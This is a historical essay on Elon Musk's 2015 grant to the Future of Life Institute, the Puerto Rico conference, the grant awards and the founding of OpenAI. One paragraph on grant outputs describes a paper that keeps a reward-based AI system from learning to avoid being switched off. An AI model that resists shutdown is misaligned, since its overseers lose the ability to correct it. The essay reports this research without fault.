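# Elon Musk's 2015 Grant to the Future of Life Institute and the Founding of OpenAI

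## How Elon Musk came to fund AI safety research

In January 2015 Elon Musk, who runs the rocket company SpaceX and the electric-car maker Tesla, pledged $10 million to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a small nonprofit in the Boston area. FLI used the pledge to run the first open grant competition in AI safety research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend and to prevent them from causing serious harm. That December Musk co-founded OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit laboratory and now builds some of the most capable AI systems in the world. Historians, participants and critics have drawn different lessons from his two roles about the ties between people who fund safety research and people who found AI companies. Judging those lessons requires knowing how the gift came about. The usual short account, that a conference of AI researchers agreed that safety mattered and their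 agreement moved Musk to give, is partly wrong about the order of events.

### The field and FLI in 2014

At the end of 2014, two small institutes did nearly all the work called AI safety. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, led by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, worked mostly on broad questions of long-run strategy. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley had its own technical agenda, with little emphasis on deep learning, the method of training large neural networks on data that today's AI systems are built on. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) puts the two institutes' combined spending that year at $1.75 million. According to separate AI Impacts figures, the US National Science Foundation spent $184.87 million on "information and intelligent systems" in 2014, more than a hundred times as much.

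The $1.75 million covers only organisations that explicitly worked to reduce existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster) from superintelligent machines. It excludes mainstream computer science on verifying and controlling software, some of which may well matter for safety, but it is the relevant figure for money given specifically for safety. At the 2014 rate, Musk's $10 million would have funded the whole field for nearly six years.

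Stigma was a problem as well as money. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and FLI's president, recalls in *Life 3.0* (2017) that mainstream AI researchers often took talk of AI risk for scaremongering, and that many of the researchers he knew who were worried kept quiet for fear of looking alarmist. Tegmark is the main witness to most of what follows, and not a disinterested one.

Tegmark and his wife, Meia Chita-Tegmark, conceived FLI in January 2014. They recruited Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who had run another nonprofit and its physics grant competitions with Tegmark for about a decade, and Viktoriya Krakovna, a doctoral student in statistics at Harvard. The fifth founder, Jaan Tallinn, who had helped create Skype, agreed after an hour's conversation to fund the new body at up to $100,000 a year. At a first meeting in the Tegmarks' house on 15 March, about thirty students, professors and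 others agreed that FLI's first major goal should be to make AI safety research mainstream. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), which explains why the foundation later added money to Musk's, describes FLI as an "all-volunteer organization" and calls that model inexpensive but somewhat risky.

FLI's first project was an opinion piece by Tegmark, the physicists Stephen Hawking and Frank Wilczek, and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the standard AI textbook. The New York Times and many other newspapers turned it down. It ran on the Huffington Post instead and, by Tegmark's account, prompted extensive coverage that lasted for the rest of the year.

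### Musk's earlier ties to AI

Musk invested in AI companies before he gave money to FLI. He was an early investor in DeepMind, the London company that Google bought in January 2014 for about $650 million. He invested $5 million in 2013, according to Greenspun's *Elon Musk and the founding of OpenAI*, a blog post that quotes at length from a biography of Musk. Musk also invested in Vicarious, a Californian AI start-up. In June 2014 he told CNBC that he had not made these investments for the return: "I like to just keep an eye on what's going on" (Weiss, 2014, *Elon Musk*). He brought up the *Terminator* films in the same interview, and Fortune (2017) later wrote that worry about that kind of AI drove him to invest in DeepMind.

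The evidence for that motive is Musk's own statement, made after the DeepMind sale. It may be true, since an investor can learn things that an outsider cannot. But an investor also funds the work that worries him, so Musk was already funding the development of advanced AI, citing his fear of it, before he funded research on making it safe.

Musk's public warnings grew sharper over the following months. On 2 August 2014 he recommended Bostrom's new book *Superintelligence* on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which Tallinn had co-founded with the philosopher Huw Price and the astronomer Martin Rees, publicised the remark in *Elon Musk warns of dangers from artificial intelligence* (2014). In October, a student asked Musk about AI at an MIT space symposium. He answered that it was probably "our biggest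 existential threat", that he was inclined to want some regulatory oversight, and that "with artificial intelligence we're summoning the demon". CSER reported his remarks within days and mentioned that he had joined its advisory board "several months ago".

That means he joined CSER around the time of his first contact with FLI, or somewhat earlier. FLI therefore did not have to win Musk over to the subject, because he had read Bostrom and was advising an academic centre on existential risk.

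### The Puerto Rico conference

FLI spent most of 2014 preparing "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges", a meeting held in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015 and paid for by Tallinn. Tegmark wanted to bring AI researchers together with people outside the field, such as Bostrom and the MIRI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been warning about the dangers of AI. Most AI researchers had either ignored or resented them. FLI kept journalists out and imposed the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may not reveal who said what.

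The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists the programme and the organising committee. The committee included all three founders of DeepMind (Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman), Russell, Google's director of research Peter Norvig and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. One session dealt with AI's effect on the economy, another with how and when anyone might create human-level AI, and a third with law and ethics. Musk spoke on the Sunday evening, alongside Bostrom, Tallinn and the Cornell computer scientist Bart Selman. Their session was about whether an "intelligence explosion", a runaway process in which AI systems improve themselves, was science or fiction.

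The participants agreed on little, but it was new for such a group to agree on even that. Almost all of them signed an open letter that Tegmark summarized as a call for the field to aim for "beneficial intelligence" rather than intelligence of any kind. The letter's most alarming word was "pitfalls", and it came with a list of research topics that FLI's volunteers had drafted beforehand and the participants revised. Musk tweeted a link to the letter on 11 January, and more than eight thousand people eventually signed it.

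The signatories did not promise to slow down or to avoid competing with one another. The Last Invention's podcast episode about the meeting, *The Scouts* (2025), gives the impression that they did, but the "race avoidance" clause Tegmark reads in it comes from the Asilomar AI Principles, which FLI drew up at a second conference in January 2017. Tegmark writes in *Life 3.0* that those principles could never have passed in Puerto Rico. Not everyone accepted that advanced AI was dangerous, either. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by reward), defended the view at the meeting that digital minds are a natural and welcome next step in evolution.

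Several of the guests in Puerto Rico later founded or led AI labs. The biographies in Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015) include Ilya Sutskever, then a research scientist at Google, who co-founded OpenAI eleven months later and Safe Superintelligence in 2024. Paul Christiano, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, later led alignment work at OpenAI. Suleyman left DeepMind's parent company in 2022 to co-found Inflection AI and now runs Microsoft's AI division. Musk founded a second AI company, xAI, in 2023. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who were central to the founding of OpenAI along with Musk and Sutskever, appear in neither the biographies nor the caption of the group photograph. Neither does Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. *The Last Invention* also names Altman and Amodei among those who did not make it to Puerto Rico.

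### The pledge and its date

FLI announced the gift on 15 January 2015. Musk said that leading AI researchers were calling AI safety important, and "I agree with them, so I'm today committing $10M" to research on keeping AI beneficial (Siegel, *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial*, Robohub, 2015). He also joked on Twitter, "It's all fun & games until someone loses an I" (*Elon Musk Just Donated $10 Million To Keep Robots From Murdering You*, Jalopnik, 2015). According to CSER (2015), most of the money was to go to technical AI research and the rest to related work in economics, law, ethics and policy. FLI opened applications a week after the announcement.

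Taken alone, Musk's statement describes a donor whom a scientific consensus has persuaded. Tegmark gives a different sequence. He contacted Musk after the August tweet and spoke to him by telephone a few weeks later. In that first call Musk agreed to join FLI's scientific advisory board and to attend the conference, and the two already discussed a research programme that Musk might fund and that FLI would announce in Puerto Rico. They met in person at MIT in October, in a small room behind the stage, to plan further. (Some retellings move the announcement itself to MIT in 2014, but Tegmark describes only this private talk.)

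On 27 December Musk nearly withdrew. He told Tegmark over a bad line that he did not think the plan would work, because a safety programme might create a false sense of security and let reckless researchers continue while only professing to care about safety. Tegmark does not report a direct answer to this serious objection. He says they talked at length about the benefits of making the topic respectable and drawing more AI researchers into it. When the line dropped, Musk emailed an offer of $5 million over three years, then added, "Maybe we should make it $10M?"

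In Puerto Rico Musk went through the detailed plans for the grants with the Tegmarks in their hotel room and approved them. The announcement was due on the evening of Sunday 4 January. A quarter of an hour before the session, Musk's assistant rang to say that he might have to call it off, since SpaceX was two days from an important launch and did not want competing headlines. They settled on a compromise: Musk would tell the room that he was giving a large sum without saying how large, and the guests would keep it to themselves until after the launch. (The podcast has him promise $10 million on the spot. Tegmark's version, written much closer to the event and with a reason for the omission, is the more credible.)

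If these dates are right, the agreement that the researchers reached in Puerto Rico cannot have led to Musk's offer, because he made the offer six days before the conference opened. But the prospect of respectable support was part of what Tegmark could offer Musk on the telephone. Musk could also have backed out until the Sunday evening, so what he saw in San Juan may have kept him from doing so, although his one hesitation there was about rockets.

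The consensus that Musk cited as his reason for giving was partly the work of people who hoped he would fund the research. Tegmark writes that the possibility of Musk's money "electrified" FLI and made its members redouble their efforts to build a good conference and gather support among researchers. The signatories could still have been sincere. Tegmark had asked the speakers to stay in their seats that evening without telling them why, which suggests that at least some of the signatories knew nothing of the gift.

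Tegmark's chronology seems credible, although he published it more than two years later and his organisation had gained a great deal from the gift. It undermines the neater story in FLI's own announcement, and people seldom invent details that undermine their own story. Other contemporaries reported only the order in which events became public. Open Philanthropy, for example, correctly wrote that Musk announced the donation "following the conference", but a reader can easily take this to mean "because of the conference".

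### Four meanings of "entanglement"

The same mistake is easy to make on a larger scale about FLI's grants and OpenAI. Writers who call the funding of safety research "entangled" with the founding of frontier labs (the organisations that build the most capable AI systems) may mean any of four things, each requiring different evidence.

Accounts that link the FLI grant to OpenAI may mean only that Musk funded both. He pledged money to FLI and then to OpenAI, and bank records and tax filings can establish the amounts and dates. He could have made both gifts without either affecting the other.

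They may mean that the same people were involved in both. The lists of founders, advisers and guests from 2015 do overlap heavily. Tallinn co-founded both FLI and CSER. Moss (2014) names Hawking, Tegmark and Russell as members of CSER's advisory board, and Musk then joined that board as well as FLI's. Sutskever was a guest in San Juan and joined OpenAI within the year. But the field had only two institutes and $1.75 million in funding, so almost any two projects would have shared people. The overlap is therefore weaker evidence of a special connection than it would be in a large discipline.

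To say that one event caused another, for instance that the Puerto Rico conference led to OpenAI, is a much stronger claim. It depends on what would have happened without the conference, which neither a guest list nor a sequence of dates can establish. Musk's pledge shows that dates can be misleading, since he made the offer before the conference but the public learned of it afterward.

Finally, "entanglement" can mean that a donor influences what researchers study or what they feel free to say. Musk had opportunities to do this. He approved the plan for the grants and sat on FLI's scientific advisory board, and some of his money went to a centre that he advised. University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) reports that FLI gave a joint grant of £1 million to the Future of Humanity Institute and CSER, funded by Musk and Open Philanthropy. Whether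 he used these opportunities depends on who wrote the call for proposals, who chose the recipients and what conditions came with the money.

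## The 2015 grant round: terms, awards and results

FLI could commit only about $6 million of Musk's $10 million to the first competition, and it had to pay that out at $2 million a year for three years. Open Philanthropy, which worked with FLI throughout the competition, describes the even payments as a restriction on Musk's gift, but does not say whether Musk or FLI chose the $6 million limit. The payment schedule probably came from Musk, since he had also spread his first offer to Tegmark over three years.

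The Silicon Valley Community Foundation, a public charity, held the grant money in a donor-advised fund and made the grants that FLI, the fund's adviser, recommended.

### Why short projects were hard to fund

Under the three-year rule, each dollar FLI gave to a one-year project would have left two dollars unspent. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Grants Timeline* (2015), the grants were all to start on 1 September 2015, and applicants generally asked for the same sum in each year of their project. If FLI had split the first year's $2 million into $1.5 million for three-year projects and $500,000 for one-year projects, it would have needed only $1.5 million in each of the next two years. It would have paid out $5 million in all instead of $6 million.

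Open Philanthropy's $1,186,000 was not subject to this rule, so it could pay for short projects while Musk's money went to long ones. Howie Lempel, the foundation's program officer for global catastrophic risks, also helped applicants spread one- and two-year budgets over three years. The foundation estimated that about ten projects would have lost something without his help. FLI still had to issue its three-year awards as a series of one-year grants, which made it harder for the winners to plan hiring and get their universities' approval.

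Open Philanthropy had not planned its gift from the start, but followed the competition in case good proposals went unfunded. Around May it told FLI that it expected to give at least $1 million, and at the panel's final meeting in late June it set the exact sum to cover every proposal the panel thought among the strongest. It complained that its relationship with FLI was awkward, because FLI was its partner in judging the proposals but was also asking it for money, and so had a reason to praise them. When Open Philanthropy read the first-round proposals itself, it found significantly fewer very strong ones than FLI's poll of the reviewers had suggested.

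### How FLI chose the projects

FLI limited the competition to research on making AI "more robust and/or beneficial", rather than more capable. In its *Grants RFP Overview* (2015), FLI gave priority to work that would still matter if AI became far more capable than it was then. FLI expected to spend about half the money on computer science, a fifth on policy, and the rest on education and a combined category of law, ethics and economics.

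Applicants first submitted a short summary, which was 300 to 500 words for an ordinary project. A panel assembled by FLI decided which applicants could submit a full proposal of up to 15 pages. Outside experts reviewed the proposals confidentially, then a panel of scientists ranked them and adjusted their budgets. Nearly 300 applicants requested a total of $105 million, about fifteen times what FLI had to give, and roughly one in eight received a grant.

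FLI capped overheads (the share of a grant that a university keeps for buildings and administration) at 15%, and some applicants did not know whether they should negotiate this with their institutions. FLI also emailed the finalists, "Please do whatever you can to lower your project's budget." It told them that a $250,000 project had a much better chance of being funded than a $500,000 one, and that a $100,000 project had a better chance still.

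Open Philanthropy thought this advice might have done some damage. Several applicants told the foundation they were thinking of withdrawing. They stayed in, but some strong proposals from leading institutions did drop out between the rounds. The foundation suspected that this was part of the reason deep learning was under-represented among the winners, though it never asked those who withdrew why. If the foundation was right, the first open competition in AI safety partly missed the technology on which OpenAI and its rivals later built their systems.

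There is no evidence that Musk helped to choose the projects. Neither FLI's published rules nor Open Philanthropy's two accounts of the round mention him taking part in the selection, and Open Philanthropy had people in the room when the panel settled the awards. FLI declined to name its reviewers in its *Grants F.A.Q* (2015), which is standard practice among scientific funders, so outsiders cannot check the full list of sixteen. But Open Philanthropy published its grievances in some detail, including a misunderstanding over a press release, and interference by a donor would have been more serious than any of them. FLI's staff did read both accounts before publication. On this evidence, Musk influenced the round through its terms. He approved the plan, and the payment schedule affected which projects FLI could afford.

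### The awards

In *And the winners are…*, Tegmark (2015) announced on 1 July that FLI would recommend 37 teams for funding and planned to give them about $7 million over three years. FLI later published totals of $7.1 million, in its *2015 Annual Report* (2016), and $6.5 million, on its current page about the round, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*. The individual awards in the annual report add up to $6,704,830. Musk's $6 million and Open Philanthropy's grant came to $7,186,000, about $480,000 more than the listed awards. Some of the difference may have paid for peer review, which has its own line in FLI's accounts. Winners had to justify their funding again each year, so the $6.5 million figure may reflect grants that FLI later cut or did not renew.

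The largest award by far was a joint grant of $1.5 million to Oxford and Cambridge for a research centre, with Nick Bostrom as principal investigator. It was the most that FLI had offered for any centre and made up more than a fifth of the money. Bostrom explained in the Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI* that the centre would study the long-term effects of AI and the policies that might limit its dangers. Four other awards, totalling $448,807, paid for conferences and teaching.

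That left 32 ordinary project grants, most of them small. The median was about $129,600 and the mean about $148,600, for work that often lasted three years. Ten of the 32 fell below $100,000, the bottom of the range FLI had advertised. AI Impacts, the research project that later estimated the field's total spending, received $49,310. Grace (2015) told supporters in *New funding for AI Impacts* that this grant and a further $8,700 from Bostrom's institute were enough for one part-time researcher until September 2016.

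Stuart Russell's project at Berkeley received the largest of these grants, $342,727. He wanted AI systems to work out what people value by watching what they do. But people often fail to get what they want, so a machine that assumed they always succeed would misjudge their values. For example, it would infer from the lack of a cure for cancer that people do not care about the disease. Russell's team also planned to study how a machine should divide its limited time between deciding what to do and doing it.

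Paul Christiano, also at Berkeley, received $50,000 for "Counterfactual Human Oversight". He proposed a system that does what its human operator would have told it to do if consulted. This design falls between a system that asks a person to approve every decision, which is safe but slow, and one that pursues a fixed, possibly wrong goal without supervision. He named two problems to solve: the system might predict the operator's instructions wrongly, and the operator might not understand the task well enough to give useful ones.

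Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University, then president of the main professional association for AI, received $200,000 to study what he called "unknown unknowns", situations that a system's designers did not anticipate. He planned algorithms that would detect unexpected events, rule out unsafe actions before searching for the most useful one, and request help from a human. Grants also went to people who worked on law and politics, including Heather Roff of the University of Denver, who received $136,918 to define what "meaningful human control" of autonomous weapons should require and to compile a database of weapons that already had some autonomy.

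### Amodei, Christiano and the overlap of people

Dario Amodei, then a researcher at the Chinese internet company Baidu and a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, served on FLI's review panel. In a later review of its grant, Open Philanthropy reported that he argued for 11 proposals in the first stage and that 10 of them advanced. It believed, but was not certain, that those 10 would have failed at that stage without him. Four eventually received grants, and the panel rejected another four. Open Philanthropy could not tell from its notes whether the panel had rejected the last two or the applicants had withdrawn them.

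Amodei joined OpenAI in 2016, left at the end of 2020 and co-founded Anthropic in 2021. OpenAI did not exist when he sat on the panel, so he cannot have been choosing projects on its behalf. The round may have influenced him, however. Open Philanthropy listed his engagement with AI safety among the things the round might have improved, but it had little confidence in this, and he was already advising the foundation on the subject before the panel met.

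Christiano moved to OpenAI in January 2017 and left in January 2021 to found a research nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center. Another winner, Long Ouyang, received $99,750 to make programming tools that act on what a user means and not only on the literal request. He also joined OpenAI and was first author of the 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a language model trained with human feedback to follow instructions. Both grants supported interests that the researchers later pursued at OpenAI, but this is weak evidence that the grants shaped their careers. Christiano had been a guest in Puerto Rico before he applied, and his $50,000 grant was small compared with everything else that might have drawn him to OpenAI.

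The people who ran the round had close ties to those who applied. Daniel Dewey, who helped FLI administer it, was a research fellow at Bostrom's institute, and Bostrom won the largest award. Open Philanthropy disclosed that Nick Beckstead, one of the analysts involved in its decision, was a friend and former colleague of Dewey and still an associate of Bostrom's institute. Five applicants also had ties to that institute. Open Philanthropy employed a former director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which submitted two proposals. MIRI's director at the time shared a house with two Open Philanthropy analysts, one of whom, Helen Toner, joined OpenAI's board in 2021.

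Nothing in the record suggests these connections decided an award, and the foundation thought the panel had not unduly favoured either the existing safety community or mainstream academics. In a field this small, a panel with no such ties would have had few members who knew the subject. But the disclosures cover only Open Philanthropy's staff, and FLI published no equivalent list for its own reviewers.

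### What the grants produced

About a year and a half into the projects, Open Philanthropy repeated FLI's count of 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops. According to the Future of Life Institute's *2016 Annual Report* (2017), the 87 were workshops that the winners "organized and/or participated in", and the grants had paid for only 15. The winners published another 33 papers in 2017.

One of the better-known papers came from the award to Bostrom. Stuart Armstrong of Bostrom's institute and Laurent Orseau of DeepMind described a way to keep human interruptions from influencing what a reward-based system learns, so that it does not learn to avoid being switched off. Musk's gift had helped pay for joint work with a frontier lab within a year of the awards.

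Bostrom's award also supported a 2016 paper on openness in AI development, in which he warned that sharing source code and scientific results could intensify competition between AI developers and leave less room for safety precautions. Musk had co-founded OpenAI a few months earlier on a promise to share its research. Bostrom was therefore publicly questioning a central idea of his donor's own laboratory, although one paper cannot prove that Musk's money had no effect on what researchers felt free to write.

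Open Philanthropy tried to estimate how much of this work would have happened without the grants, which paper counts do not measure. Dewey, who by then ran the foundation's work on AI risk, picked out four projects as particularly likely to help the field grow. He thought nine more were promising and unlikely to have happened without the competition. But eight grants had gone to people or groups in the effective altruism movement (which tries to find the most effective ways of doing good) who he thought would have been fairly likely to do similar work anyway. These numbers are rough, because Dewey had not studied the projects in depth and was judging a competition he had helped to run.

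The foundation estimated that about eight of the 37 projects had been below the funding line before it added its own money. By the end of their first year, six of these had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. FLI might have funded some of the eight anyway by trimming other grants. Lempel concluded that the results justified the money but was less sure that they justified the time he had spent.

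The review also left the foundation more worried about relabelling, in which researchers describe work that they would have done anyway as safety research. FLI had foreseen this practice, which it called "fishing for money", and said that it would neither fund such proposals nor renew any that were funded by mistake. But they can be hard to recognise. FLI's list of safety publications for 2016 includes a paper by Aijun Bai and Russell on a planning method that lets a machine look further ahead by treating similar situations as one. The method makes AI more capable, and FLI had said it would not fund work that did so. Yet the paper also bears on Russell's question of how a machine should use limited thinking time, so a reviewer could honestly have classed it as either safety or capabilities research.

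### The $4 million held back

Most of the money for the first round reached researchers. Judging from its annual accounts, FLI spent about $2.6 million on research grants in 2015, $2.2 million in 2016 and $1.2 million in 2017, a total of roughly $6 million. FLI's *2018 Annual Report* (2019) records some further payments to the first winners.

When it announced the awards, FLI said it would spend the remaining $4 million of Musk's gift on whichever areas proved most promising (the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*). It opened a second competition in December 2017. By then other funders had entered the field, but FLI thought most of them dealt with near-term problems, so it restricted the competition to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can outperform people at all cognitive tasks (the Future of Life Institute's *2018 International AI Safety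 Grants Competition*, 2017). FLI kept the two-stage review, the 15% limit on overheads and the donor-advised fund, but lowered the expected grant size to between $50,000 and $400,000.

This time 181 teams asked for $47 million, and ten of them shared $2 million. The political scientist Allan Dafoe, then at Yale, received $276,000 for a programme on the governance of AI, and The Anh Han of Teesside University received $224,747 to study how to get competing developers to keep safety agreements. Two winners from 2015, Owain Evans and Stefano Ermon, won again. Musk gave the money, and both rounds were part of his original $10 million pledge (Conn, 2018, *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust*).

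The two rounds account for $8 million of the pledge. FLI's announcements and annual reports up to 2018 do not explain what happened to the other $2 million. Musk may have paid it later or not at all, or FLI may have used it for something other than these competitions. Fortune's *Elon Musk gave $5.7 billion to charity last year* (2022) mentions a later gift of $4 million from the Musk Foundation to FLI, but does not connect it to the 2015 pledge.

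## The founding of OpenAI and Musk's money in it

In the spring of 2015, while FLI's panel was still judging proposals, Musk began discussing a second AI project with Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator (YC). Their emails became public through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI and OpenAI's replies to it, and *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* arranges them chronologically. Altman made the first written proposal, and Musk accepted it within a month.

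### Altman's proposal

On 25 May Altman wrote to Musk that he had been wondering whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". In that case, he thought, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested that YC start a "Manhattan Project for AI", in which a nonprofit would hold the technology on behalf of the world and the researchers could earn what they might at a successful start-up. Musk replied two hours later that it was "probably worth a conversation".

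Altman shared FLI's worry, but he wanted to change who built advanced AI first, whereas FLI's grants paid for research that any developer could use.

Altman sent a fuller plan on 24 June. The lab would start with seven to ten people and aim to create the first general AI, which it would use for "individual empowerment". Altman thought the safest future was one in which many people had such technology, and he wrote that "safety should be a first-class requirement". When it was not obvious how to use the technology for the good of the world, five people would decide: Musk, Altman, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, was the main funder behind Open Philanthropy, which was settling its contribution to FLI's grants that month. Altman does not say whether he had asked Moskovitz, who was not among the donors OpenAI named when it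 launched.

Altman also had a letter ready that called for AI regulation. He proposed holding it back until the lab was under way and offered to leave Musk's name off it. Musk replied that night, "Agree on all". A week later, FLI announced the winners of the grants Musk was funding.

None of the released emails from 2015 mentions FLI, its conference or its grants. This is weak evidence that Musk saw the two projects as separate, because the parties to a lawsuit about OpenAI's corporate structure had little reason to produce emails about anything else. The collection also contains nothing from the five months between 24 June and 20 November, when the plan became an organisation.

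### The quarrel with Page and the meeting in Hawthorne

Two well-known stories about OpenAI's origin took place in those five months. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) describes an argument between Musk and Larry Page, then Google's chief executive, at Musk's birthday party in Napa Valley in July. Page looked forward to a world in which many kinds of intelligence competed and the best won. When Musk objected that machines would destroy humanity, Page called him a "specieist", someone who favours humans over digital life. Musk later said the insult was "the last straw". A few weeks later he had dinner with Altman and several researchers at a Silicon Valley hotel, and according to this account the dinner led to OpenAI.

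The other story comes from Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026), a biography of DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis. When DeepMind sold itself to Google, its founders insisted on an independent board to oversee its most advanced work. Hassabis hoped that the best AI researchers would join a single careful project instead of racing one another. He gave Musk, a possible rival, the honour of hosting the board's first meeting at SpaceX's headquarters in Hawthorne, California, to commit him to that idea. Musk and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, listened to DeepMind's founders present their plans. Four months later Musk was co-chair of OpenAI, a competing lab, and Hoffman was one of its donors. Hassabis was angry, and Mallaby calls what the two men did a double-cross.

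Metz and colleagues date the Hawthorne meeting to 14 August 2015, just over seven weeks after Musk had agreed to Altman's plan, so neither the meeting nor the July quarrel can have given him the idea of a rival lab. The dates also make his conduct at Hawthorne look worse if he did not tell his guests about the agreement. But his three-word email committed him to very little, and what he heard from Page and Hassabis may have made a loose agreement firm.

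Musk saw DeepMind as a rival. He already held shares in the company and had tried to buy it before Google did. At the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows' Book Launch Series*, Mallaby said Hassabis refused partly because Musk had no serious computing power at the time. Musk therefore needed "a new plan" in 2015, and Altman supplied one. In February 2016 Musk told Greg Brockman, another OpenAI co-founder, that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news because of what he called its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". According to PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified*, alarm about Hassabis recurs in the documents released in the lawsuit.

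The talk of safety may still have been sincere. In *Sebastian Mallaby on AI Safety and the Race for Superintelligence*, an interview with Mounk, Mallaby said that the first discussions between Musk and Altman were all about being safer than DeepMind, and he called them "a competitive safety thing". Someone who believes that the main danger is one company controlling advanced AI will see competing with that company as a safety measure. Wanting to protect the world from Google and wanting to beat it would have led Musk to do much the same things in 2015. His behaviour two years later, when he had a chance to control OpenAI himself, is better evidence of which mattered more to him.

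### The November plan and the launch

On 20 November Altman proposed a nonprofit with a board of three: Musk, himself and Ilya Sutskever, the Google researcher who had been a guest in Puerto Rico. The three would elect two outsiders by majority vote. The bylaws would require the board's consent before the release of any technology that "potentially compromises the safety of humanity", and the researchers' employment contracts would refer to this rule.

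The rule would have applied to releasing dangerous technology but not to building it. In his reply, Musk did not comment on the rule but objected to the lab's dependence on YC and to paying researchers partly in YC stock. He thought it "probably better to have a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit" (a C corp is an ordinary company). OpenAI (2024) published this exchange as evidence that Musk had questioned the nonprofit structure from the start. He had, but he also went along with it, and by 8 December he was drafting an announcement that called OpenAI a nonprofit free of any obligation to make money.

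OpenAI launched on 11 December. Musk and Altman were co-chairs, Sutskever was research director and Brockman was chief technology officer. FLI posted the announcement on its website the same day (Conn, 2015, *OpenAI Announced*). It added no comment and did not mention that Musk was paying for FLI's grants.

The founders wrote that human-level AI could benefit society enormously or damage it just as much "if built or used incorrectly". They promised to share any patents with the world and to encourage researchers to publish, but did not mention the board's power to block a release. Musk's and Altman's drafts of 8 December had both promised to spread AI technology "as broadly as possible". The final text, three days later, qualified this to "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely".

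The founders were less committed to openness than most readers would have assumed. In January 2016 a correspondent, whose name is blacked out, warned Musk that giving powerful AI to everyone might increase the danger. Sutskever replied to Musk and the others that it would make sense to be less open as they came closer to building AI, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short term because it helped with recruitment, and Musk answered "Yup".

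Recruitment also shaped the launch. Musk told Altman that "the whole point of this release is to attract top talent". On the morning of the announcement, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to everyone who had agreed to join. The next day OpenAI raised the founding team's salaries from $175,000 to $275,000 a year, more than twice the median FLI project grant.

### The $1 billion and what Musk paid

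The announcement named nine donors: Altman, Brockman, Musk, Hoffman, the investors Jessica Livingston and Peter Thiel, Amazon Web Services, Infosys and YC Research. Together they had "committed $1 billion", of which OpenAI expected to spend only "a tiny fraction" in the next few years.

When Brockman sent Musk a draft of the announcement in November, Musk replied that they needed a much larger number than $100 million "to avoid sounding hopeless" beside Google and Facebook. He proposed the $1 billion figure and added, "This is real. I will cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide." The public heard of a joint commitment by nine donors, but Musk's private promise to cover any shortfall may be why some trial reports describe the whole $1 billion as his own pledge.

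In a court brief that drew on its tax filings, OpenAI (2025) put the total charitable contributions it received from 2016 to 2020 at about $133.2 million, or 13% of the commitment. Neither the announcement nor Musk's email set a deadline, so the shortfall alone does not prove that anyone broke a promise. But if the other donors were never going to give more, Musk's private guarantee would have obliged him to pay about $900 million.

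Musk testified in April 2026 that he had contributed $38 million to OpenAI "in strict monetary terms", according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026). Three years earlier he had written on X that he had donated $100 million. He argued in court that he had also given OpenAI his reputation and ideas, and that it would not exist without him.

The $38 million consisted of quarterly donations and rent for OpenAI's offices (Bloomberg, *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*, 2026). Musk testified that he gave $5 million a quarter and paid $3 million a year in rent, possibly through 2020 (the trial blog *Live updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's court battle*). Even if none of the $38 million had gone to rent, it would have covered fewer than eight payments of $5 million, so he cannot have given that amount every quarter for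 two years. Altman testified that he gave $3.75 million when the lab started.

Other reports put Musk's gifts at about $44 million or $45 million. On 7 January 2026, *OpenAI Can't Ax Musk's Fraud Claim Over For-Profit Plan* (Eslinger, 2026) put the disputed donations at $45 million. Nine days later, in the same legal publication, *OpenAI, Microsoft Must Face Musk Fraud Fight In April Trial* (Atkins, 2026) put them at $38 million. Later payments cannot explain the difference, because both figures appeared in the same month of the court case. Rent is not an obvious explanation either, because the $38 million figure already includes it.

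The figures may differ because of the route the money took. According to OpenAI's brief, Musk gave no cash directly to OpenAI. He gave it to two donor-advised funds and to YC, which collected donations for the new lab, and these bodies later passed money on. The total Musk paid out could therefore differ from the total OpenAI received. The higher figure might also include non-cash gifts, such as the Teslas he gave to Sutskever and others. Both explanations are guesses, and the $38 million that Musk stated under oath is the safer number.

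On that figure, Musk gave OpenAI almost four times what he had pledged to FLI, and nearly five times the $8 million that FLI's two competitions account for. His donations were just under 4% of the $1 billion and, if all of them are included in OpenAI's $133.2 million, about 29% of the donations up to 2020. In the lawsuit he claimed about 60% of the "early funding", which could be true only of a shorter period. The difference in pace was even greater, since FLI's first competition could pay out $2 million of his money a year, less than half of what he was giving OpenAI each quarter.

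### Why Musk left

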